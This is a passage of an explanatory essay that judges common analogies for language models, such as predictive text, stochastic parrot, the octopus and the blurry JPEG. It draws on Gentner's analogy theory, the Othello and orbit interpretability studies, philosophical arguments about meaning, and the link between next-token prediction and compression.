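# Analogies for generative AI: parrots, emulators, ghosts and vehicles, and how well each describes language models

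## How language models are built, and how to test an analogy

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The programs that produce text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are built on language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. Few users know how these programs work, and even the engineers who build them can explain only part of what happens inside. So people explain language models by analogy (including metaphor and simile), comparing them to the predictive text on a phone, a parrot, a compressed copy of the web, an emulator, an actor, a ghost, a bicycle or a self-driving car.

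These comparisons draw attention to different things. Someone who thinks of a parrot will expect repetition, and someone who thinks of a self-driving car will wonder who is liable for a crash. To judge between the comparisons, one needs to know how a language model is built and what happens when it runs. One also needs to know how analogies teach, which psychologists were studying long before ChatGPT.

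### Pretraining

The adjustable numbers inside the network are its weights. They start out random, so the output is noise at first. Pretraining, the first training stage and the one that uses the most text, gives the weights useful values by repeating one exercise an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text, written mostly by people, and assigns probabilities to what comes next.

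The network handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while the earlier GPT-3 treated "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41". They think this uneven splitting explains much of the trouble such models had with arithmetic on longer numbers. The training text comes from encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Later models have gone well beyond that.

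Most current models use a design called the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Its central mechanism, self-attention, lets the network weigh earlier tokens by their relevance to the one it is processing. When it reaches the word "it", for example, the network can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Each model therefore has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Text outside the window has no effect on the output unless training has left some trace of it in the weights.

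A single number, the loss, measures how well the network did on each token. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | tokens so far)

This example uses invented probabilities and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assumes that only five tokens could follow the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

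| Next token | Probability | Loss if the text goes on this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stove | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| table | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| counter | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| floor | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| moon | 0.03 | 3.51 |

If the training text goes on with "stove", the loss is 0.51. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. Perhaps "stove" now gets 0.61 in the same place, and the loss falls to 0.49. If the text had gone on with "moon", the loss would have been seven times as large and the push on the weights harder. Engineers follow the average loss over many tokens. An average of 1.61 would mean that the model is about as unsure as someone who picks among five equally likely tokens, since 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 5. (With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits, which is the link between prediction and compression.)

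The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network computes them. The network could complete a stock phrase with something close to a table of word counts, but being able to add helps it predict the next digit in a column of sums. "Next-token prediction" therefore describes a task, and much of the disagreement over analogies comes from treating it as a description of the mechanism.

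### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. When given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. A developer can encourage it to answer by writing the opening of a conversation in which a helpful expert replies to a member of the public, and letting the model continue. Post-training makes this helpful behaviour dependable.

Post-training usually begins with people, or now often other models, writing good replies to a range of requests. The network trains on these with the same loss as in pretraining. Raters then compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score that accounts for these choices. In a common version, raters choose a reply with score *a* over one with score *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so they should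 choose a reply that scores 2 over one that scores 1 about 73% of the time.

The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version, because otherwise it tends to learn replies that score highly but that people don't like.

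Some tasks don't need a rater, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. Developers have relied heavily on rewards from such checks to train recent models. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes whatever led to a correct result more likely, including long stretches of intermediate working before the answer.

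Reinforcement learning changes what the model's probabilities mean. In pretraining, the right answer is always the next token in the text. In reinforcement learning there may be no such text, and the model can earn its reward with a sequence of tokens that nobody ever wrote. The network still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how a web page would continue. An analogy based on imitating human writing therefore fits the base model better than it fits the model after reinforcement learning.

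### Generating text

Producing text takes one more step, called sampling. If the five probabilities for the kettle sentence are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "stove" covers 0 to 0.60, "table" covers 0.60 to 0.80, and so on. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.71, it falls in the range for "table", so the program adds "table" to the text. The model then runs again on "She put the kettle on the table" to produce new probabilities, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

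Developers can raise or lower the odds of the most likely tokens with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. "Stove" rises from 0.60 to 0.86 and "table" drops from 0.20 to 0.10. The same random number, 0.71, now gives "stove". Random sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers. The sampling step doesn't check the sentence against an actual kitchen, and an unlucky token, once drawn, becomes part of the text on which everything after it depends.

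What a user types goes into the context window and affects the output from there, but the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Assistant, agent and product

A language model processes a conversation with a chatbot as one growing document. The document usually opens with instructions from the developer that the user does not see. The user's messages and the replies follow, with special tokens marking where each begins. When a reply is due, the model continues the document. The assistant is the character in those replies, which is usually polite and tends to call itself "I". Post-training shapes that character, and the developer's instructions adjust it.

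An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The model writes a request, in an agreed format, to open a file. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model runs again and writes a change to the code. The software then applies the change, runs the tests and adds any error messages to the context. This may continue for hundreds of steps, so small error rates matter more than in conversation. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and no mistake could be corrected, a 100-step task would succeed about 37% of the time. An agent that reads its own error messages can correct many mistakes, so its actual success rate may be higher. An agent's mistakes can also have immediate effects. A wrong command may delete a file before anyone reviews it, whereas a wrong sentence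 in a chat has no such effect until someone acts on it.

The product a customer gets combines one or several models with hidden instructions, a search tool, filters, stored notes from past conversations and a screen design, and a company runs it under terms of service. Two products can contain the same model and behave quite differently. A company can also change the model inside a product without changing the product's name.

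In everyday speech, "AI" can mean a base model, an assistant, an agent or a product. The objection that AI only predicts the next word is about how a base model was trained. "The AI was rude to me" is about an assistant, "the AI wiped my calendar" is about an agent, and "the AI keeps my messages" is about a product. All four remarks may be true at once, and an analogy that suits one can be useless for another.

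### How an analogy carries knowledge

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the most influential account of how people use analogies. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), Gentner argued that someone who draws an analogy asserts that a structure of relations in one domain also holds in another. The familiar domain is the source, and the one being explained is the target. Gentner calls the source the "base", but this report avoids that term because it could be confused with "base model". The mapping is the list of correspondences between the source and the target.

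Her main example compares the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as the planets. Some facts about the sun are attributes, which describe a single object, such as that it is yellow or hot. Others are relations between objects, such as that the sun attracts the planet, that the planet revolves around the sun, and that the sun is more massive than the planet. An analogy carries over the relations but not the attributes, so this one doesn't fail because the nucleus isn't yellow.

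Some relations carry over better than others, however. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner explains this by what she calls systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass belongs to such a system because if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to revolve around the planet. Heat could change without affecting the orbits. The system is based on two equations of the same form, in which gravity and electrical attraction both weaken with the square of the distance.

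Gentner distinguishes analogy from two other kinds of comparison. In literal similarity, both attributes and relations match, as when we compare another star and its planets with our own solar system. In a mere appearance match, only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, and the resemblance supports no further conclusions. A chat window that looks like a message from a friend seems to be a match of appearance, and any deeper likeness to the friend would need separate evidence.

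Once people have the mapping they go further. If the source contains a relation connected to the shared system and the target has no counterpart yet, they fill the gap. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls the results candidate inferences, and stresses that nothing guarantees them. They have to be consistent with the mapping, they must not contradict what is already known about the target, and where someone has a goal in mind they should bear on it. (The psychologist Keith Holyoak gave goals a larger role, and defined analogy itself as similarity with respect to a goal.)

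The planetary model of the atom shows how an analogy can fail. Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911 and proposed that electrons orbit it like planets around the sun. APS News' *March 6, 1913* (2012) recounts that, under classical physics, such electrons would spiral inward and every atom would collapse. Planets don't do this because they carry no comparable electric charge to radiate their energy away. Niels Bohr revised the model in 1913 by allowing only certain orbits, each with its own energy, which explained the spectrum of hydrogen. According to CERN's *Atomic flashback*, quantum mechanics then replaced the orbits with clouds of probability, which show where an electron is likely to be. The analogy was right about the small, heavy centre and the attractive force but wrong about the paths, and it was useful partly because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

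In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested whether people reason from analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. They used electricity, which people tend to picture either as water in pipes or as a crowd pushing through passages. The water picture should help with batteries, because stacking two tanks on top of each other doubles the pressure while placing them side by side does not, and batteries behave the same way. The crowd picture should help with resistors, because two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one. The experimenters gave 36 students problems about such circuits and then asked how they had pictured electricity. The analysis covered only the 15 who had kept to one picture throughout. The seven who thought of water did better on batteries than on resistors, and the eight who thought of crowds did the reverse.

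Those students had chosen their own pictures, so some other difference between them might explain the result. In a second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the pictures to 18 students. When asked about two resistors side by side, students taught the crowd picture answered that the current would stay the same or rise 93 per cent of the time (it rises), compared with 63 per cent for students taught a water picture. But the students taught to think of water tanks had no advantage on questions about batteries, because they did not understand water tanks. They answered only 35 per cent of questions about the flow from tanks in various arrangements correctly.

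Each group had only five to seven people, so the numbers carry little weight on their own. The failed prediction is still the most useful result for anyone who explains language models, because an analogy can convey only what the listener knows about the source. Many people have used an emulator or flown in an aircraft on autopilot without knowing how either works, and comparing a language model to one of these may lead them to apply a mistake they already had.

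Surface similarity also biases which comparisons people think of. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to argue a case by analogy when a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, offered a parallel. When the case resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. If the same holds for chatbots, people will first compare them to things they resemble on the surface, and their folk theories of language models will start from those comparisons.

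### Four questions for any analogy

We can draw questions for testing an analogy from Gentner's theory and from the distinction between base model, assistant, agent and product. Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, is a good trial case. Its builders have stored a sensible reply to everything a questioner could say, and it converses by looking replies up. Most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models work like Blockhead as the sceptical hypothesis that evidence has to overturn.

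The first step in testing an analogy is to identify which of the four things it describes. Blockhead is a claim about the model and the source of its answers, and has little to do with the assistant's manners or the product. Confusing these things causes practical problems. *Blinded by Analogies*, an essay from the early months of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, describes people who mistook a language model for a search engine and were disappointed when they got a single, often wrong answer instead of an accurate list of results. A search engine was a poor comparison for the model, but it is a much better one for a product that has a working search tool and shows its sources.

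The next step is to match each part of the analogy to a part of the model. In Blockhead's case, the stored replies correspond to training text held in the weights, and looking up a reply corresponds to computing the next token. The match is imperfect, because the weights contain no list of replies and the output comes one token at a time. The comparison could still hold, since a network could in principle behave like a lookup table without being structured like one. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised millions of randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to learn.

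The main way to test an analogy is to check what it predicts. A lookup machine, for example, should do well on questions whose answers it has stored and fail on new ones. This is why researchers worry about contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. Gentner reports a dispute of this kind over analogy problems. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 did well on them, but Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on similar problems from outside the training data. The second result is evidence against the more generous reading of the first. It doesn't show that the models work like Blockhead, which should fail on new problems altogether, and the models tested are now several generations old. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can both recite long passages and blend patterns into new text. Some analogies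 may be vivid but yield no prediction that can be checked, so there is no way to find out whether they are right.

The last test is to ask what the analogy hides. Blockhead draws attention to storage and leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including rewards for solutions that nobody had written down. It also leaves out agents, which can run a test and read a result that did not exist when training ended. Ordinary technical words can hide things in the same way. In a 2022 paper for designers, summarised in *Metaphors for AI*, Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton point out that "training" and "learning" are metaphors too, and that "learning" suggests a model will generalise from its examples as a person would.

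## The model as predictive text or a parrot

Many people explain a chatbot as autocomplete, a bigger version of the phone feature that suggests the next word. Critics often prefer "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance. The two phrases express different claims, though people use them interchangeably. Calling a chatbot autocomplete is mainly a claim about how it works, that it picks a likely next word and does nothing else. Calling it a parrot adds a claim about meaning, that it has no access to what the words are about. Experiments inside a network can test the first claim directly, but whether they bear on the second depends on what one takes meaning to be.

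### Predictive text

Predictive text and language models do have a common ancestor. The linguist Emily Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, the slides of a talk, traces both to the n-gram models that Claude Shannon described in 1948. An n-gram model counts words. A trigram model looks at the previous two words and estimates the probability of the next one from how often it followed those two in a collection of text:

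p(stove | on the) = count("on the stove") / count("on the")

Suppose "on the" occurs a million times in the collection and "stove" follows it 500 times. The probability of "stove" after "on the" is then 0.0005, whether the sentence began with a kettle or a horse, because the model uses only the two preceding words. If it used more, there would soon be too little data. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and most ten-word sequences in a new text don't occur in the collection, so there is nothing to count. Models of this kind were still good enough to rank spelling corrections and guess words typed on a phone's number keys.

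A Transformer learns the same task without a table of counts, and the difference shows in simple grammar. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A program that relied on the nearest noun would continue with "is", but modern language models favour "are". In one experiment they describe, models that had only seen subjects and verbs side by side still made them agree when many words came between. In another, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity (the numbers its layers compute as they process text), and the model got worse at agreement. "Autocomplete" therefore describes the task accurately, but it will mislead anyone who assumes that a language model works like the keyboard on an old phone.

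### The octopus and the parrot

The argument behind the parrot analogy comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They say that understanding an expression means recovering what the speaker intended to communicate. They argue that a system exposed only to form can never learn meaning.

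Their thought experiment has two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at finding patterns, and after listening for a long time it cuts B off and answers in B's place. When A admires the sunset, the octopus can reply that it looks like a lava lamp, because similar remarks have drawn similar replies. When A describes a new coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is a good enough reply. Then A, who has only a stick, writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do. In her slides, Bender had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answer for the octopus, and one of its replies was "The bear is chasing me!"

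Bender concludes that the octopus did not learn meaning, because learning it would have required access to the outside world, where the octopus could form and test guesses about what A and B intended. She also concludes that the earlier exchanges worked because A, an active listener, made sense of the replies.

GPT-2's answer only weakly supports this, since current assistants give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the training text contains plenty of such advice. The argument can then still stand in principle, but we can no longer use it to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

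Bender uses a second thought experiment to answer the idea that more text might help. She asks whether you could learn Thai if you had unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but no one to talk to and no books containing pictures or any language other than Thai. You might look for a translation of a novel you know by heart, but that works only because you bring in knowledge from outside. She adds that children learn a language with a caregiver who is paying attention to the same thing they are, not from television or radio alone.

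The parrot itself arrived in 2021, in a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data without any reference to meaning. (Real parrots are social and fairly intelligent, so the comparison relies on a popular idea of the bird.)

Most of that paper addressed the question in its title, whether language models can be too big, rather than the parrot comparison. Much of the argument concerned environmental harm and who bears it. In her slides, Bender compares an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. She points out that the benefits go mainly to speakers of English and a few other languages, while rising seas and floods threaten people in the Maldives and Sudan, whose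 languages the models barely serve. A large collection of text also isn't necessarily diverse. About two thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and women and girls made up at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. Filters that remove pages with sexual words probably remove LGBTQ sites as well. The four researchers wanted developers to collect no more text than they could document, and they worried that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it.

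In 2026 the Italian magazine Internazionale wrote that almost all of this had been lost, and that people now say "it's just a stochastic parrot" to end a discussion that the phrase should start.

### Where the comparison works

The parrot and phone keyboard analogies both describe pretraining correctly, and they show a good reason to distrust language models. Training on text rewards likely continuations, which can be false. Bender therefore thinks language models are a poor choice for finding information, and argues that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right 70 per cent. The slide doesn't give her reason, but presumably people stop checking the more accurate system. Her warning has become more relevant as models have improved. She is more open to uses where the content hardly matters or is easy to check, such as conversation practice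 for language learners and minor characters in games.

The comparison is also right about readers. People expect fluent text to have an author who means something by it, so they read meaning into it. Bender's example is machine translation, where readers assume a smoother translation is more accurate.

The parrot analogy has a worse record as a forecast of what models would be able to do. Millière and Buckner report that the best language models solve competition mathematics problems that require a proof (the models' new results in research mathematics belong with the emulator analogy). The same models can still get a reworded version of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers wrong. Much of the evidence for such failures comes from models of 2023 and 2024, but sceptics fairly point out that a right answer to a familiar question is little evidence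 of how the model got it.

### Why the objective doesn't fix the mechanism

Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't imply that this is all it does or that it can't reason. Many people make this inference, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training and assumes that the training task fully describes what the system does.

Addition illustrates the second mistake. Suppose a network has to predict the digits after the equals sign in lines such as "347 + 285 = 632". It could store every answer, which takes a million entries for pairs of numbers below 1,000, or it could use the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Both methods give the right digits on the training text, so they have the same loss, which is the only measure the training algorithm uses to compare them. Their answers can differ only on sums that the text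 left out. Which method a network learns depends on its size, its design, the variety of the examples and the path that training happens to take. A small network trained on many examples can't store the whole table, so it is more likely to learn the rule.

Training a network to predict text doesn't limit it to learning surface statistics, but good predictions alone don't show that it has learned the underlying rule. To find out, researchers have to examine its internals or test it on new cases.

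### A board that nobody described

The first well-known attempt to look inside a model used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any line of opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer only on lists of moves. Each playable square was a token, so a game was a sequence of up to 60 arbitrary symbols. The network was given no information about the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

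Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, that fell to 0.01 per cent. To test whether the network had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

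They then looked for the board with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some feature from a network's internal activity. Here the feature was whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer the probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. If the network relied on that internal board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have copied those predictions from its training games. A follow-up, *Emergent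 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), used the same network and found that a simpler, linear probe could read the board if discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

So a next-token predictor can build and use a representation of something that never appeared directly in its training data. But Othello is a small, closed system with exact rules, and we can't infer from the result whether a commercial language model does anything similar with ordinary text.

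### A rhyme chosen in advance

Poetry is a good place to check, because a rhyme has to fit a line the model hasn't written yet. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models picks the rhyme word before it writes the line. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests this with a new method. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand varied texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later in the text. They could then see which words were active inside the model at a given moment and swap one for another.

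Researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". Claude produces one token at a time, as the autocomplete comparison suggests, but in this case the word planned for the end of the line affected its choice of the earlier word "morning".

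The same method picked up intermediate steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, which the sentence never mentions. The pattern for "spider" was active midway through the network, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70 per cent in the other two. The researchers considered whether the "spider" pattern simply contains part of the pattern for "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network. The animal swap took effect earlier, which suggests that the model computed the animal first and then used it to get the number.

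Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and the swaps often fail. The researchers call the method approximate and incomplete, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swaps of number words worked poorly, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers differently or their method misses them.

Another part of the study is kinder to the autocomplete view. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Claude to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish as if nothing had happened. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that with the most active of these patterns deleted throughout,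 Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, while its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Much of a model's fluent prose thus seems to need none of this machinery. That doesn't make it a matter of word counts, because the network was still keeping track of the language by some other route. (The summary calls the patterns "thoughts", an analogy in its own right, and makes no claim that Claude is conscious.)

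### Orbits without gravity

The best evidence on the other side comes from a network that predicts superbly and appears to have missed the point. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from their geometry. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that applies to other problems too:

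F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force itself. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's predictions. For one random sample of solar systems, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which is nonsense. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

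The test may be a little harsh, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, and the network had only positions to learn from. That might excuse getting the dependence on mass wrong. But three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether, even though it can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a test using Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether two games that lead to the same board got the same answer. A Transformer that had already learned to play legal moves scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.708. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong in places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, so those networks had kept little more of the board than they needed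 to predict the next token.

This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. Their intervention showed that the network uses an internal representation of the board to choose the next move. Vafa and colleagues tested whether it also relies on that representation when learning a new task, and found that it mostly doesn't. Millière and Buckner describe further work suggesting that the Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. Both teams studied small networks trained on a single kind of data, so neither result necessarily applies to a large language model with varied training and several rounds of post-training. Together, the results show that a network trained to predict the next token may hold more than surface statistics, but may still lack the theory a person would use even when its predictions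 are almost perfect.

### Whether the output means anything

A model with an elaborate internal representation of a board could still lack meaning, like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, because they defined meaning as a relation to something outside language. Philosophers call the problem of how words get connected to things the grounding problem. For example, someone who knows no Thai and tries to learn it from a Thai dictionary finds each word defined only by other Thai words, and never learns what any of them refer to.

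One reply uses Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers that goes back to an original naming, and a speaker at the end of the chain can use the name while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. Models learn from text full of names with such chains behind them. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this to argue that a model's words could refer to things in the world, provided the model counts as part of the linguistic community. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend the name in the same way as the person they got it from. Steffen Koch answers that a design built to reproduce patterns of use serves the same function as that intention, and Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement. Neither answer easily accounts for new names, such as those a model gives to the parts of a figure it has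 drawn out of keyboard characters, because no earlier speaker used those names for those parts.

The philosopher Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks the appeal to Kripke is unnecessary. Suppose he says "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", with a feeling for its grammar but no idea what it means. He has still uttered a Swahili sentence about a dog, and the sentence may be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks their output is like his Swahili sentence rather than the dust. He criticizes the parrot paper for inferring, from the premise that nobody intends anything by the text, that the text has no meaning.

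Green's criticism succeeds against the claim that the output is meaningless, but not against the octopus thought experiment. Bender distinguishes the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends by it, and defines understanding in terms of the speaker's intent. The octopus's sentence about bears has its ordinary English meaning, but the octopus may still not understand it.

In a different reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that words like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" get their meaning from their place among other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine, but the term is still meaningful. Ned Block, who developed the underlying theory, held that meaning also requires connections to perception and action, and a model trained only on text has neither in any obvious sense.

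Post-training complicates the argument further. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences favours internal states that help produce accurate statements, and so gives those states the function of representing the world. An octopus rewarded whenever A's catapult worked would have a narrow way to test its guesses. The 2020 argument concerns systems exposed only to form, so it applies well to a base model trained on text, but less clearly to an agent that runs code and reads the result.

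Bender (2026) remains just as critical in *Artificial Intelligence*, where she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing phrase since its inventors put it in a grant proposal. She counts language models among the "synthetic media generating machines", and treats them, protein-folding programs and chess engines as separate systems built for separate purposes. She thinks grouping them together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This is a fair objection to much loose talk about AI, but it is less convincing for language models themselves, since one model can translate, summarise and write code.

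Her older worry about accountability may be the hardest part of the parrot analogy to answer. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) argues that models are very good at following the norms of a language but entirely unable to take responsibility for what they say. A person who makes a claim can be asked to defend it and blamed if it is false. On Leighton's account, a language model is never answerable in that way, however much its internal activity turns out to represent.

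## The model as a compressed copy or a library

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed copy of everything on the web in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay for The New Yorker. Unlike the autocomplete and parrot analogies, his comparison offers an explanation of how a model comes to hold so many facts and why it gets some of them wrong in such convincing detail.

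### A photocopier that changed the numbers

Chiang starts with a German building firm that copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine in 2013. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. Modern photocopiers scan a page and compress the scan. This one saved space by storing a single image for regions it classed as similar, including the three area labels.

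Compression is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if some information is permanently discarded, as with a JPEG photo. A heavily compressed photo looks blurry, so people can see that something is missing, but the wrong labels on the floor plan were sharp and readable, so nothing in their appearance showed the error.

Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet and want to save a copy of the web on a server with one per cent of the space they need. They would have to store statistical regularities instead of the words, so they could recover the gist of a page but not its text. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this copy, and that its false statements are compression artefacts like the labels. He compares its imitation of style to image software, which fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours. When ChatGPT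 is asked to describe losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it fills in text between the two. He also thinks rephrasing makes ChatGPT seem cleverer, because we would mistake a program that only quoted web pages for a search engine.

The analogy caught on quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called it "brilliant" in a blog post on 9 February. It is more specific than most such analogies because it implies claims about storage and error that researchers can check.

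### Prediction as compression

Any program that predicts text can also compress it without loss, using a method called arithmetic coding. The method is sampling run in reverse. The program starts with the text and finds a number between 0 and 1 that would have produced it, whereas in sampling it draws a random number to choose the next token.

In the invented kettle example, "table" covered the stretch from 0.60 to 0.80. Suppose the next word is "and", and the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.70, "and" 0.25 and "by" 0.05. The program divides the stretch for "table" in those proportions, so "and" gets the part from 0.74 to 0.79. Any number in that range stands for "table and". Five binary digits are enough to specify such a number, because 11000 covers the numbers from 0.75 to just over 0.78, all inside the range. Someone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover both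 words.

The range is 0.05 wide, which is the probability of the whole continuation (0.20 × 0.25). A narrower range takes more digits to pin down, and the number of binary digits, or bits, comes close to

bits = −log₂ p(first token) − log₂ p(second token) − …

Here the total is 2.32 + 2.00 = 4.32 bits, which rounds up to five. If a full stop is just as likely after "stove" as after "table", the more predictable ending "stove." takes only two bits.

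This sum is the pretraining loss added up over the text, using base-2 logarithms. Rounding adds at most a couple of bits to a whole text of any length. Training that lowers the loss therefore also shortens the compressed files the model could produce, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats learning to compress and language modelling as equivalent.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the standard program gzip, although Wikipedia was also among its training data. More surprisingly, a model trained mainly on text shrank the images to 48.0 per cent and the speech to 21.0 per cent.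 PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, 30.3 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, which doesn't change the ranking.)

These figures leave out the size of the model. The recipient needs a copy of it to decode the file, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, so sending one gigabyte of text takes more than 140 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues also trained a Transformer with 3.2 million weights on part of the same Wikipedia text. It compressed the text to 17.7 per cent of its original size, counting the model's weights, but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

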